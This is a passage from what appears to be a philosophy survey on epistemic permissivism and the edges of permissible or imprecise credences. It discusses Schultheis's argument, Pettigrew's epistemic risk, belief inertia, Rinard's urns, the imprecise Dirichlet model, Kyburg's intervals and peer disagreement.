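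Bradley concludes that no credence is dominated, but on Schultheis's definition this doesn't follow just from Matt's being unsure about each credence. If Matt thought that 0.5 was permissible in every situation in which 0.7 was, then 0.5 would still dominate 0.7. Bradley can answer this by appealing to the drug. If it may have made Matt's reasoning go badly wrong, then perhaps the real range runs only from 0.6 to 0.7, which includes 0.7 and leaves out 0.5.

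This is a good answer to the argument as Schultheis states it, though a slightly different argument might avoid it. Suppose Matt is 99% confident that 0.5 is permissible and 90% confident that 0.7 is. Someone who liked the original argument could say that Matt should have whichever credence he thinks is most likely to be rational. But that rule has bad results for defenders of Uniqueness. Suppose one of them is 40% confident that the evidence requires a credence of 0.2, 30% confident that it requires 0.6, and 30% confident that it requires 0.61. The rule tells them to have a credence of 0.2, even though they are 60% confident that the right credence is about 0.6. The rule goes wrong because it treats a credence that is slightly off as just as bad as one that is far off.

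The other option is to reject premise 1 and say that Matt should be certain exactly where the range begins and ends. Bradley suggests that anyone with good enough access to the principles of rationality to be certain that 0.5 is permissible would also be certain whether each other credence is. That doesn't seem to follow, because being certain about clear cases doesn't usually make someone certain about close ones. Someone looking at Schultheis's tree can be certain that it is taller than a person without knowing whether it is 667 or 668 inches tall.

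Schultheis allows that ideally rational people may know the exact edges. But then ideal reasoners would have many permissible credences to choose from, while ordinary jurors would have only one. She finds this odd, because permissivists often say it would be too demanding to require Matt to have a credence of, say, exactly 0.6453. Bradley replies that Permissivism is about the relation between evidence and hypotheses, so the limits of ordinary jurors were never a good reason to believe it. This is fair, but permissivists who accept it lose one of their more appealing arguments.

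Matt could also avoid doubting his own credence by always assuming it is in the middle of the range, the reply to Horowitz that Schultheis also rejects. With a credence of 0.3, he would then wrongly take the range to run from about 0.1 to 0.5, and Abby, at 0.7, would wrongly take it to run from about 0.5 to 0.9.

Smith offers a simpler way to avoid the argument in *Unacknowledged Permissivism*. She holds that nobody can ever rationally believe that they are in a permissive case, so Matt can't rationally be certain that several different credences are permissible. Schultheis grants that a view like this escapes her argument. But permissivists often argue from examples like the jury, and she asks why a philosopher could know that the jurors' case is permissive if the jurors couldn't. Smith holds that her view is compatible with the intuitive reasons for permissivism.

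### Taking the risk of being irrational

Bradley grants premise 3, but it may be the weakest of the three. Pettigrew rejects it in *Life on the edge*, a post on the M-Phi blog, because some irrational credences are better than some rational ones. Suppose someone has a credence of 0.91 in a proposition and 0.1 in its negation. These add up to 1.01, so they are incoherent and therefore irrational. The person then learns that credences of 0.1 in the proposition and 0.9 in its negation would be rational. By Schultheis's principle, they should switch. But they are very confident that the proposition is true, and if it is, switching would make them far less accurate.

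Perhaps premise 3 should apply only to people who don't have a credence yet. They have no opinion that would make a credence of 0.5 look worse than 0.7, so it seems reasonable for them to choose 0.5, which is certainly rational. Pettigrew replies that rational credences can still have different advantages. By the Brier score, a credence of 0.5 in Jones's guilt has an inaccuracy of 0.25 whether or not he is guilty. A credence of 0.7 has an inaccuracy of 0.09 if he is guilty and 0.49 if he isn't. Matt might accept some risk of being irrational for a chance at an inaccuracy of 0.09, or because 0.7 is more informative about Jones's guilt than 0.5.

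Pettigrew develops this with an account of why people may differ in their credences. Suppose each person has a limit on how much inaccuracy they are willing to risk, and the rational credences for them are those whose inaccuracy can't exceed it. A limit of 0.49 permits every credence from 0.3 to 0.7. (Pettigrew also counts the inaccuracy of the credence in the negation, which doubles the limits and inaccuracies given here.) Matt's limit is 0.49, but for all he knows it could be anywhere from 0.36 to 0.64. He is therefore sure that the credences from 0.4 to 0.6 are rational for him and unsure about 0.7. The lowest inaccuracy he could get from a credence he is sure about is 0.16, while 0.7 could get him 0.09, and Pettigrew thinks it is rational for him to adopt 0.7.

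This example is less convincing than the first. Matt's limit is meant to settle how much inaccuracy he will risk for the chance of a good score. If the limit is really 0.4, then a credence of 0.7 risks more than he is willing to accept, and the limit already takes into account the chance of a score of 0.09.

Pettigrew's other reply is better. He says that what is rational for Matt depends on his actual limit, whether or not he knows it. Similarly, expected utility theory tells people to choose the option that is best by their actual credences, even if they aren't sure what those are. Telling them to go by their beliefs about their credences instead wouldn't avoid the problem, because they might be unsure of those beliefs too, and the theory has to stop at some level. So if Matt's limit is 0.49, a credence of 0.7 is rational for him despite his doubts.

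Jackson (2026) notes in *The Case for Epistemic Options* that Pettigrew's view leaves unclear when people's attitudes to risk are fixed and when they can choose them. If Matt can choose his limit together with his credence, he has no hidden limit to be wrong about. He could then be unsure whether 0.7 is permissible only because he was unsure which limits are permissible.

More generally, Dorst (2018) argues in *Higher-Order Uncertainty* that people's credences don't have to fit their opinions about which credences are rational. If that is right, Matt can rationally keep a credence of 0.7 while doubting that it is rational.

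Dorst (2021), in *Be modest*, considers the simpler rule that nobody's credence should be at the edge of the credences they think might be rational. This rule implies that nobody can rationally be uncertain about which opinions are rational. Part of the reason is that someone who rationally has the highest credence that could be rational can't think a higher one might be, so the rule doesn't allow them to be uncertain. Schultheis can't rely on this rule, because premise 1 requires Matt to be uncertain. Her own principle is narrower and forbids an edge credence only when it is dominated.

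A similar argument in ethics makes premise 3 look more plausible. Suppose you think that giving some money to charity is very probably supererogatory (good but beyond what duty requires). Giving is certainly permissible, and there is a small chance that keeping the money is wrong. In *Rejecting Supererogationism*, Tarsney argues that you may be rationally required to give, and that the objections to this kind of reasoning can largely be overcome. But giving is also the morally better act, so there is no moral reason to keep the money. Matt does have a reason not to move to 0.5, at least if his credence is already 0.7, because he expects the move to make him less accurate.

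### Whether someone at 0.7 should move to 0.5

If Matt's credence is 0.7, he expects a credence of 0.5 to be more inaccurate than his own by 0.2² = 0.04. Schultheis doesn't think this entitles him to keep his credence. She imagines Jill, a basketball fan who is highly confident that her favourite team will win the championship. A trusted friend tells Jill that she always overestimates the chances of good outcomes. It would be dogmatic of Jill to reply that she expects her own credence to be the most accurate. According to Schultheis, Matt can't give this reply either, because evidence that a credence is irrational is also a reason to doubt its accuracy.

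She is right that Matt can't defend his credence just by pointing out that he expects it to be the most accurate, since people with absurd credences expect the same of theirs.

But Jill's friend has told her that her credences are regularly too high, and Matt has no such information about himself. Jill should lower her credence by roughly as much as she usually overestimates. Matt has a 10% doubt, and if it is correct, the range stops at 0.65 and his credence of 0.7 is too high by at least 0.05. If he weights the two possibilities by their probabilities, he might move to 0.9 × 0.7 + 0.1 × 0.65 = 0.695. A move to 0.5 would be 40 times as large. Schultheis could say that he needn't move to 0.5, since he is also certain that 0.6 is permissible, but a move to 0.6 is still 20 times as large as his doubt seems to justify.

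So Matt may have a reason to lower his credence slightly, but he has no good reason to move to 0.5 if his aim is accuracy. Premise 3 implies otherwise because it lets any doubt about a credence's rationality outweigh any expected loss of accuracy. The premise is more plausible for someone who hasn't formed a credence yet, but once Matt has gone through the evidence, he will usually already lean towards some credence.

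### Unknown edges and unprincipled ones

Schultheis's argument works only if people can't locate the edges exactly, whether or not those edges are principled. Suppose a permissivist allows any precise credence from 0 to 2/3 that a marble drawn from Ellsberg's urn is blue. These edges have an explanation, and anyone who knows that 30 of the 90 marbles are red can work them out. Someone whose credence is 2/3 has no reason to wonder whether it is too high, so premise 1 fails.

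Suppose instead that people are told only that the number of red marbles equals the number of primes below 120. There are 30 such primes, so the upper edge is still at 2/3 and has the same explanation as before. But someone who can only estimate the number of primes will be unsure where the edge is, so Schultheis's argument applies to them. Conversely, the argument wouldn't apply to an edge with no explanation if everyone knew exactly where it was.

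So a permissivist who explains the edges, as Forrester demands, answers Schultheis only if the explanation also helps people find them. Positing a sharp edge that nobody can ever locate makes things worse for the permissivist, because it guarantees that premise 1 is true.

### The edges of a credal set

The argument doesn't apply to the edge of one person's credal set. Suppose the evidence requires everyone to have the imprecise credence from 0.3 to 0.7 in Jones's guilt. The set then contains a probability function that gives his guilt a probability of 0.7, but neither Matt nor anyone else has a credence of precisely 0.7. A precise credence in the middle of the range wouldn't be safer for Matt to adopt, because on this view the evidence forbids every precise credence.

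Matt may still be unsure whether the required interval stops at 0.7 or 0.71. If so, he is in the same position as any other defender of Uniqueness who doesn't know exactly which attitude the evidence requires. Since he isn't certain of any interval, he has no safe one to move to. Choosing a narrower interval wouldn't help, because leaving out a function that belongs in the set is as much a mistake as including one that doesn't.

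This changes if the evidence permits several credal sets. Suppose a person's interval may begin anywhere from 0.2 to 0.4 and end anywhere from 0.6 to 0.8. Matt can be certain that the interval from 0.3 to 0.7 is permissible but unsure about the interval from 0.2 to 0.8. By premise 3, it is then irrational for him to have the wider interval, and the permitted intervals shrink towards a single interval just as the permitted numbers shrank towards 0.5. Permissivists who replace precise credences with imprecise ones therefore still need an answer to Schultheis. Rejecting premise 3 is as good an answer for them as it is for Matt when his credence is 0.7.

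## Edges fixed by evidence, known chances and expert opinion

Defenders of imprecise credences would like the evidence alone to fix every edge of a credal set, as it does in Ellsberg's urn.

### The chances that the evidence leaves open

The most direct way to get such edges is to include every chance that the evidence leaves open, as Joyce did for the Mystery Coin. White, who opposes this view, called the general rule the Chance Grounding Thesis. It allows a precise credence only to people who know the chance.

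Suppose we learn that the factory behind the Mystery Coin can only make coins whose chance of heads is between 0.2 and 0.7. The credence in heads then ranges from 0.2 to 0.7. It stops at 0.7 rather than 0.71 because the factory can't make a coin with a higher chance of heads.

Joyce thinks the thesis is slightly too strict. Suppose an urn holds coins of unknown bias, and every coin with a 0.9 chance of heads has a partner with a 0.1 chance, every 0.7 has a 0.3, and so on. If someone picks a coin at random, it could have any chance of heads, but the symmetry makes 0.5 the right credence in heads. Vallinder's *Imprecise Bayesianism and Global Belief Inertia* amends the thesis to allow for this. In the amended version, each member of the credal set spreads probability over the possible chances, and the set contains every spread that fits what the person knows. All the spreads that fit the paired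 coins are symmetrical, so they all give heads a probability of 0.5.

Both versions need an account of which chances the evidence rules out. Carr objected that for an ordinary coin there is no definite point where the excluded chances begin. Suppose, for example, that a coin lands heads in 500 of 1,000 tosses. A coin with a 0.51 chance of heads would be about 0.8 times as likely as a fair coin to produce that sequence, and one with a 0.6 chance would be over 700 million times less likely. The support drops off smoothly between 0.51 and 0.6, and the tosses are strictly inconsistent only with chances of 0 and 1.

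If "ruled out" means inconsistent with the evidence, the edges are sharp and have an explanation, but a thousand tosses barely narrow the interval. If it means made very improbable, the interval does narrow, but someone has to decide how improbable something must be to count as ruled out.

A lot of evidence doesn't seem to be about chances. Vallinder has a friend, Jakob, who loves spicy food and has eaten phaal, an extraordinarily hot curry, a few times in the past year. A credence of 0.001 that Jakob will have phaal tonight is clearly too low, and 0.9 is clearly too high, but it's hard to say which chances we have excluded. Past events are even harder to handle, because on the usual view they now have a chance of 1 if they happened and 0 if they didn't. A juror who can't tell whether Jones committed the murder may have to leave both chances open. Vallinder points out that this can lead to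 a credence running from 0 to 1.

### Belief inertia

Suppose someone starts with the whole interval from 0 to 1 for the Mystery Coin and then tosses it 1,000 times. To see what happens to their credence, it helps to use a family of spreads called Beta distributions. Each has two positive parameters, *a* and *b*, which work like imaginary heads and tails that the person has already seen. Its probability for heads on the next toss is *a*/(*a* + *b*) at the start, and after *n* heads in *N* real tosses it becomes

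(*a* + *n*)/(*a* + *b* + *N*).

If the coin lands heads 500 times, the member with *a* = 4,900 and *b* = 100 falls from 0.98 to 5,400/6,000 = 0.9. But the member with *a* = 28,900 and *b* = 100 falls from about 0.997 to 0.98, so some member still has a credence of 0.98. More generally, for any *t* strictly between 0 and 1 and any large enough *b*, the member with *a* = [*t*(*b* + *N*) − *n*]/(1 − *t*) ends up exactly at *t*. So although the members have moved towards 0.5, the credence still runs from 0 to 1, and it will do so after any finite number of tosses. This is the belief inertia in Castro and Hart's dilemma.

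Joyce accepts the result because he thinks someone who really knows nothing about the coin also has no view about how the tosses should change their opinion. His position is consistent, but it is hard to accept once someone has seen the coin land heads in 500 of 1,000 tosses.

Joyce also mentions a possible solution, which is to leave out the members that start very near 0 or 1, along with those that give no probability to some interval of possible chances. He doesn't endorse it because it goes beyond the evidence, and Vallinder proves that it doesn't work. Suppose we admit only members that start between 0.1 and 0.9. The member with *a* = 16,500 and *b* = 2,500 starts at about 0.87, and after our 1,000 tosses it is still at 0.85. In general, for every value strictly inside the starting interval, some member will have that value after the tosses, however the coin lands, so the person's credence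 never becomes narrower than it was at the start.

The trouble comes from how stubborn the members are, which depends on *a* + *b*, and limiting their starting values does not limit this sum. Vallinder suggests instead that neither parameter can be more than *m* times the other, and says that learning then becomes possible. This seems to be a mistake, because the ratio of *a* to *b* determines only a member's starting value. With *m* = 9, the starting values run from 0.1 to 0.9, and the restriction still allows the stubborn member with parameters 16,500 and 2,500.

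### Rinard's urns

In *Against Radical Credal Imprecision*, Rinard (2013) argues that the maximal interval is wrong even without any evidence. Someone who is certain that one urn, GREEN, contains only green marbles, but knows nothing about the colours in a second urn, MYSTERY, should be more confident of drawing green from GREEN than from MYSTERY. On the committee picture, every member must then give green a higher probability for GREEN than for MYSTERY. No member can therefore give green probability 1 for MYSTERY, so the credence in drawing green from MYSTERY isn't the interval from 0 to 1.

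Her opponents could reply that they only meant the numbers strictly between 0 and 1. Rinard then adds an urn with a million marbles, one white and the rest green. The person should still be more confident of drawing green from this urn than from MYSTERY, so every member's credence in green from MYSTERY must be below 0.999999.

This seems right, but it does little to locate an edge. Green is presumably also a better bet from an urn that is 90% green than from MYSTERY. At 60% this is no longer clear, and there is no obvious lowest percentage at which the urn is still the better bet. Rinard doesn't propose other endpoints, because she thinks any particular choice would look arbitrary.

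Her other argument is about learning. Either all the marbles in an urn are green or exactly one tenth of them are, and someone has the maximal credence in each hypothesis. They draw four billion marbles, putting each one back, and all of them are green. Every green draw multiplies a member's odds on the all-green hypothesis by ten. But however many draws there are, some members started with odds so low that they are still close to zero, so the credence still runs from 0 to 1.

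In this case, a small restriction on the starting interval would be enough. If it runs from 0.00001 to 0.99999, the most sceptical member gets to about 0.5 after five green draws and about 0.99999 after ten. The exact edge hardly matters, since a lower edge ten times closer to zero requires only one more draw. With the coin, restricting the starting interval didn't help, because a member can start at a moderate value and still barely respond to evidence. So the effect of an arbitrary starting edge may disappear quickly or never, depending on how many hypotheses there are and what the members think about them.

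Rinard also replies to the motivation for the Chance Grounding Thesis. We can leave out functions that give green a probability near 1 even though, for all we know, every marble in MYSTERY is green and the chance of green is 1. We would rule that out only by having zero credence that the chance is 1. In one of Joyce's own cases, a fair coin decides whether we draw from an all-blue or an all-red urn. The chance of blue is then either 0 or 1, and the right credence in blue is exactly 0.5. The argument is convincing and removes much of the reason for thinking that the edges of a credence must be the edges of the open chances.

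### From coins to everything else

Vallinder argues that inertia affects nearly every belief of someone who follows Joyce in including all and only the credence functions compatible with their evidence. Inertia might be tolerable if it affected only a few strange coins.

If such a person knows that the chance of an event is 0.3, every member of their credal set should give the event 0.3. Knowing that a coin is physically symmetrical likewise constrains their credences about how it lands. But these constraints apply only given a chance or symmetry, and don't limit the credence a member may give an event when neither is known. So before the person has any evidence, their credence in any proposition that could be true or false runs from 0 to 1.

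The person could narrow their range of credence by learning the chance, but because of inertia they can't learn chances by watching what happens. They could use symmetries only if they knew that a coin's size and the time of day don't affect how it lands. That depends on physics, and their credence in every physical theory also runs from 0 to 1. They can't rely on an expert either, because their credence that someone is an expert has the same range. Vallinder concludes that their credence in any proposition stays maximally imprecise unless their evidence logically entails the proposition or its negation. They can still make a few judgments, such as that four heads in a row are more likely than five, because every credence function in their set agrees on them.

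This argument is weakest in assuming that only chances and symmetries limit a starting credence. Many people think rationality favours simpler hypotheses from the outset, which would be a reason to leave out functions on which the sun probably won't rise tomorrow. Vallinder could reply that this preference goes beyond the evidence, which was Joyce's complaint about precise credences. The principle that we should favour simpler hypotheses also doesn't specify by how much.

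Another option is to change the learning rule so that people drop any member of the set that gave too low a probability to what they observed. Vallinder mentions using a fixed threshold and notes that the order of the evidence can then matter and that the set can end up empty. For example, a member that gives probability 1 to a coin being fair gives any particular sequence of twenty tosses a probability of just under one in a million. A threshold of one in a million therefore eliminates it if the twenty results arrive together. If they arrive one at a time, each has a probability of 0.5 and the member survives. We could avoid this by comparing each member with the one that gave the evidence the highest probability, but we'd still have to choose how much lower a member's probability can be before we drop it.

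### The imprecise Dirichlet model

Peter Walley's imprecise Dirichlet model limits how stubborn the members can be. (A Dirichlet distribution is a Beta distribution extended to more than two outcomes.) With two outcomes, the model fixes *a* + *b* at some number *s* and lets *a* take every value between 0 and *s*. After *n* heads in *N* tosses, a member gives heads (*a* + *n*)/(*s* + *N*). This gets close to its lowest value as *a* approaches 0 and close to its highest as *a* approaches *s*, so the edges are

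*n*/(*N* + *s*) and (*n* + *s*)/(*N* + *s*).

The width of the interval is *s*/(*N* + *s*). Before any tosses it is 1, as wide as Joyce's, but it falls to a half after *s* tosses and keeps shrinking towards zero. So someone can start with the maximal interval and still learn.

In the example of the stranger's bag, two of the first three objects are toothpaste. If *s* is 1, the credence that the next object is toothpaste runs from 2/4 to 3/4 (0.5 to 0.75). If *s* is 2, it runs from 2/5 to 4/5 (0.4 to 0.8). These edges have an explanation of a kind, since they follow from *s* and the objects seen so far. But they also depend on the assumption that the objects come out like random draws with a fixed chance of toothpaste, which is a strong assumption to make about a stranger's bag.

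The imprecise Dirichlet model has an advantage over the principle of indifference, because the formula for its edges doesn't include the number of categories. That number therefore makes no difference, as long as *s* doesn't depend on it. It does make a difference to indifference. Vallinder describes an urn containing marbles of completely unknown colours. Indifference gives black a probability of 1/2 if we divide the possibilities into black and not black, but 1/11 if we use the eleven basic colour terms of English. Similarly, for the bag, the precise prior that spreads probability evenly gives toothpaste 3/5 after three objects if the categories are toothpaste and everything else, but 3/14 if there are eleven categories.

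The value of *s* still has to be chosen, and statisticians usually take it to be 1 or 2. The obvious argument for a small value is that *s* is a number of imaginary observations, which shouldn't outweigh the real ones for long. It would be strange if, after someone saw a hundred objects come out of the bag, their credence still spanned half the scale, as it would with *s* = 100.

There is also an argument against setting *s* too low, which is that the set should include the precise priors people have seriously proposed for cases of ignorance. With two categories, the uniform prior has *a* = *b* = 1, so it belongs to the set with *s* = 2. Jeffreys's prior, a common alternative, has *a* = *b* = 1/2 and belongs to the set with *s* = 1. But with eleven categories the uniform prior has a total of 11, and it gives toothpaste a probability of 3/14, which is below the lower edge for both *s* = 1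 and *s* = 2. Including that probability would take an *s* above 6. If we raise *s* whenever we add categories, the edges depend on the categories again and the model loses its main advantage.

Much of the arbitrariness has therefore moved into the choice of *s*. Nothing in the bag favours *s* = 2 over *s* = 1.5, which would put the edges at about 0.44 and 0.78. The evidence couldn't favour either value in any simple way, since *s* sets how quickly to respond to evidence.

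Still, choosing one value of *s* for all such problems is better than picking two endpoints by hand in every case, and the choice matters less as observations accumulate. With three observations, the interval for *s* = 2 is wider than the one for *s* = 1 by 0.15, and after about a hundred it is wider by 0.01. But with as little evidence as the bag provides, the choice of *s* makes a large difference. With no observations, the interval still runs from 0 to 1, so Rinard's comparison of GREEN with MYSTERY counts against this model too.

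### Kyburg's intervals

Henry Kyburg, whom Carr cites for representing credences as intervals, based the intervals on known frequencies. Roughly, a person first accepts a statistical claim that the evidence supports strongly enough, such as that this coin lands heads between 47% and 53% of the time. Unless they know something more specific about the next toss, their credence that it will land heads is then the interval from 0.47 to 0.53.

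This makes the choice of what counts as "ruled out" explicit, because the person has to set a confidence level. The range from 47% to 53% is the usual 95% confidence interval for 500 heads in 1,000 tosses, but the tosses give no reason to choose 95% over 96%, just as the objects in the bag give no reason to choose one value of *s* over another.

The table below compares the two methods for a bag in which two thirds of the objects seen so far are toothpaste. The last column uses the standard exact method for a 95% confidence interval.

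| Toothpaste so far | Dirichlet, *s* = 1 | Dirichlet, *s* = 2 | 95% confidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 of 3 | 0.5 to 0.75 | 0.4 to 0.8 | 0.09 to 0.99 |
| 20 of 30 | 0.645 to 0.677 | 0.625 to 0.688 | 0.47 to 0.83 |
| 200 of 300 | 0.664 to 0.668 | 0.662 to 0.669 | 0.61 to 0.72 |

The choice of method matters much more here than the choice between *s* = 1 and *s* = 2. The confidence intervals are much wider because they are meant to cover the chances that are still open. Each member of Walley's set instead averages over those chances, and after 300 objects the averages are nearly the same. Anyone who thinks a credence should cover the open chances will find the Dirichlet intervals far too narrow, but there is no reason to object to them if Rinard is right that leaving out a function doesn't rule out a chance.

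A person who wants to be completely certain before excluding a chance will set the confidence level at 100%. The interval then always runs from 0 to 1, which is belief inertia again. Something similar happens in the Dirichlet model if *s* can be as large as we like. Both methods let people learn only because someone picked a number that the evidence didn't supply.

The effect of the confidence level also shrinks toward zero as evidence comes in, though more slowly than the effect of *s*. With 1,000 tosses split evenly, going from 95% to 99% moves each edge by about 0.01. Reducing that shift to about 0.001 takes 100,000 tosses.

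Kyburg must also choose which class's frequency to use, and more data of the same kind may not settle that choice. The next object is one of the things in this bag, but it is also one of the things strangers carry around in the street, and toothpaste is presumably much rarer in the second class. He needs rules for choosing between the classes, and different rules can lead to very different intervals.

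### The opinions of peers

The opinions of several people who have assessed the same evidence could supply the edges. In *Resolving Peer Disagreements Through Imprecise Probabilities*, Elkin and Wheeler consider disagreements between epistemic peers, who have the same evidence, expertise and powers of reasoning. Under their Reasonable Range Principle, whatever the peers adopt in response to their disagreement should lie between the lowest and highest credences among them, inclusive. Suppose one forecaster has a credence of 0.8 in rain tomorrow and another has 0.9. They shouldn't move to 0.5, because they both think rain is much more likely than heads on a fair coin.

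A precise average also stays within the range, so the principle doesn't by itself require an imprecise credence. A second example counts against averaging. One forecaster gives rain 0.4 and heads on a biased coin 0.2, while the other gives rain 0.55 and heads 0.6. Both think the coin has nothing to do with the weather. If we average their probability functions, rain gets 0.475, but rain given heads gets 0.205/0.4, or about 0.51. Someone who adopted the average should therefore be willing to pay a little to see the coin land before forecasting the weather, which is absurd.

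Elkin and Wheeler instead keep both functions as a credal set, so the credence in rain has edges at 0.4 and 0.55. They explain these edges with bets. The first forecaster won't pay more than 40 cents for a ticket worth one euro if it rains. The second would pay up to 55 cents, but learns from a peer's refusal that this may be too much. In the same way, the first would sell the ticket for 40 cents, but learns that this may be too little. So both end up buying at no more than 40 cents and selling at no less than 55.

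The set doesn't have to contain anything between 0.4 and 0.55. The functions in between are averages of the two forecasters' functions, and they bring back the mistake about the coin. The credal set has exactly two members because the two forecasters disagreed, and it would have had only one if they had agreed.

It is less clear whether the edge at 0.4 is principled. A peer's opinion bears on what it is rational to believe, since it is some evidence about whether one has misjudged the data. But if the weather data are unspecific, the first forecaster may have had no good reason to say 0.4 rather than 0.39. The edge of the group's range is then just as arbitrary as that forecaster's number.

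The edges also depend heavily on who counts as a peer. No two people have exactly the same evidence and ability, so we have to decide how close is close enough. Because the most extreme peer sets the edge, a borderline case can move it a long way. Suppose four forecasters have credences between 0.4 and 0.55, and a fifth, with a slightly worse record, has 0.7. If we count the fifth as a peer, the upper edge rises from 0.55 to 0.7. We can't exclude the fifth just because 0.7 is too high, since we would have to know where the edge was before asking anyone.

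Elkin and Wheeler allow that if nine out of ten peers agree, the reasonable response may be for the tenth to give in. This is sensible, but it reintroduces a threshold. If one dissenter out of ten may have to give in, we need to know whether two should, or three.

The Reasonable Range Principle may also have exceptions. David Christensen describes a doctor who is 97% confident that a dose is right and becomes more confident on hearing that a colleague is 96% confident. Elkin and Wheeler think this is unreasonable, because the colleague sees a slightly higher risk of error. But suppose the doctors calculated the dose independently, and each worries only about having made a mistake in the calculation. The probability that both made a mistake is 0.03 × 0.04 = 0.0012, so given that they got the same dose, the doctor should be more than 99.8% confident. That is well outside the range from 0.96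 to 0.97. The principle is more plausible for weather forecasts, where both forecasters are unsure what the same data show and neither is checking the other's calculations.

More evidence about the weather will usually bring the forecasters closer together, and then it won't matter much whether we count the fifth one as a peer. The exception is when some forecasters, like the most extreme Beta distributions, barely respond to evidence. If we keep every peer's opinion in the set, adding a peer can widen the range but never narrow it. So someone who asks more forecasters, but learns nothing else about tomorrow's weather, may end up with a wider range of credence than before.

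## Edges fixed by epistemic standards, attitudes to risk and practical stakes

Something other than the evidence must determine Walley's *s* and Kyburg's confidence level, and the obvious candidate is the person who has the credence. People with the same evidence can weigh it differently, and an error may be worse for one of them than for another. Several philosophers use such differences to explain why the same evidence permits different attitudes.

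### Epistemic standards

Schoenfield's *Permission to Believe* (2014) traces permissible disagreement to differences in epistemic standards. A set of standards is a function that takes a body of evidence and returns an attitude, such as a belief or a credence. A Bayesian's standards consist of their prior and conditional probabilities. The person must also take their standards to be truth-conducive, that is, be confident that using them will lead to high confidence in truths and low confidence in falsehoods.

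Two people can rationally disagree because their standards are both permissible and support different attitudes. Schoenfield uses this to reply to White's pill argument. Sally, an atheist, would refuse a pill that gave her a random belief about God, because she thinks her own standards are more likely to lead her to the truth. She can't defend those standards without relying on them, but Schoenfield points out that defenders of Uniqueness can't defend theirs independently either. Simpson (2017), in *Permissivism and the Arbitrariness Objection*, argues that the appeal to standards doesn't resolve the problem.

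Even if the reply works, it only explains why Sally should keep her own standards, whereas the permissible range depends on which other standards are permissible. Schoenfield thinks the most plausible version of Permissivism puts substantive limits on these. She suggests that the principles of rationality are general principles about what kinds of considerations support what kinds of hypotheses. On this view, the principles rule out some standards but leave more than one permissible, and people whose permissible standards lead them to more true beliefs than others are just lucky.

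General principles can explain some edges. Suppose exactly one of two hypotheses is true, both fit the data equally well, and one is simpler. If rationality requires only that simplicity count in a hypothesis's favour, any credence above 0.5 in the simpler one is permissible. The edge at 0.5 makes sense because a credence of 0.5 would give simplicity no weight. But there is no upper edge below 1. If new data then favour the complex hypothesis by a factor of ten, the permissible range runs from 1/11 (about 0.09) to 1. To get an upper edge at 0.9, Schoenfield would need a limit on how much simplicity may count, and the principle doesn't provide one.

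One of Schoenfield's own arguments against Uniqueness makes such limits harder to defend. She writes that, according to Uniqueness, there is some number of black ravens, perhaps 28, that makes it rational to believe that all ravens are black when one fewer wouldn't. She finds it implausible that the capacity to reason well would let anyone recognize that number. But if some standards are too hasty to be permissible, there should also be a smallest number of ravens on which some permissible standards allow the belief. If it is 12, good reasoners would have to see a difference between 11 and 12. Schoenfield could say that there is no exact number, but a defender of Uniqueness could say the same about 28.

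So epistemic standards explain why two people may differ but, as Forrester complained, not where the range ends.

### Putting every weighting into one credal set

A defender of Uniqueness can use the same materials differently. In *A defense of objectivism about evidential support*, Hedden (2015) grounds evidential support in facts about explanatoriness, which is roughly how good an explanation a hypothesis offers. He contrasts his view that evidence supports a hypothesis to a given degree with his opponents' view that it does so only relative to someone's choice of standards.

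Good explanations have several virtues, including simplicity and strength, and there may be no single right way to weigh them. An objectivist who accepts this could still require everyone to have the same credal set, with one member for each permissible weighting, instead of letting each person choose a weighting. Castro and Hart (2019), in *The imprecise impermissivist's dilemma*, direct their dilemma about starting credences against requirements like this. Schoenfield also doubts that sets help, because the evidence would still have to require one particular interval.

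An objectivist needs limits on the weightings more than Schoenfield does. If the credal set includes every positive weight for simplicity, the credence in the simpler hypothesis from the earlier example starts between 0.5 and 1. If the data then favour the complex hypothesis by a factor of 1,000, the lower edge falls to about 0.001, but the upper edge stays at 1 because of belief inertia. On Schoenfield's view, someone who starts at 0.9 falls to about 0.009. Schoenfield could permit extreme standards and accept that a few people will be very stubborn, but if the objectivist permits them, everyone's credence becomes nearly useless. To avoid this, the objectivist must set a cutoff on the weightings, and the cutoff's position needs the same explanation as the edge it was supposed to explain.

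### Pettigrew's theory of epistemic risk

Many philosophers become permissivists because they have given up on finding the one right response to very sparse or very complex evidence. Pettigrew gives a positive reason for permissivism in a blog post, *Epistemic risk and permissive rationality (part I)*. Rational people can differ in how willing they are to gamble with money, and he thinks they can also differ in how willing they are to risk inaccuracy.

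He begins with Kelly's earlier argument about belief, made precise with a framework from Kenny Easwaran and Dorst. Suppose a true belief is worth *R*, a false belief costs *W*, and suspending judgment is worth nothing. If the evidence gives a proposition probability *r*, believing it is at least as good as suspending judgment when *r* is at least *W*/(*R* + *W*). Someone who thinks a false belief is four times as bad as a true belief is good should therefore believe propositions whose probability is above 0.8. This explains where the edge between suspending judgment and believing lies for that person, but not which values of *R* and *W* are permissible.

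The argument doesn't carry over to credences, because the credence with the best expected accuracy is always *r* itself by the Brier score and nearly every other measure of accuracy that philosophers use.

Pettigrew therefore puts the attitude to risk into the decision rule instead. He illustrates the difference with someone who has £40 and refuses to pay £30 for a bet that returns £100 if a fair coin lands heads. They might refuse because each extra pound matters less to them than the last. Or they might value every pound equally but judge each option only by its worst case, which for the bet is losing £30. Pettigrew thinks some rational caution is of the second kind. He cites the Allais paradox, in which many people's choices between lotteries are inconsistent with maximizing expected value, however they value the prizes.

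His generalized Hurwicz criterion is a rule for selecting priors, the credences a person has before getting any evidence. At that point, the person has no probabilities for calculating expected accuracy, so the rule instead ranks the possible outcomes of each prior from most to least accurate and gives each rank a fixed weight. The weights add up to 1 and represent the person's attitude to risk.

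With only two outcomes, the calculation is short. A proposition *X* is either true or false, and the person gives weight *α* to the best case and 1 − *α* to the worst. A credence *x* of at least 0.5 does best if *X* is true, so its weighted Brier score is

*α*(1 − *x*)² + (1 − *α*)*x*².

Lower scores are better. This is the formula for expected inaccuracy with *α* in place of the person's own credence, so if *α* is above 0.5, its value is lowest when *x* equals *α*. Credences below 0.5 are most accurate if *X* is false, and by symmetry the lowest score among them is at 1 − *α*. The rule therefore permits exactly two credences, *α* and 1 − *α*. With *α* = 0.7, for example, credences of 0.7 and 0.3 both score 0.21, while 0.6 scores 0.22 and 0.5 scores 0.25. If *α* is 0.5 or less, moving away from 0.5 in either direction makes the score worse.

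| Weight on the best case | Permitted credences in *X* |
|---|---|
| 0 (only the worst case counts) | 0.5 |
| 0.5 | 0.5 |
| 0.6 | 0.4 and 0.6 |
| 0.7 | 0.3 and 0.7 |
| 1 (only the best case counts) | 0 and 1 |

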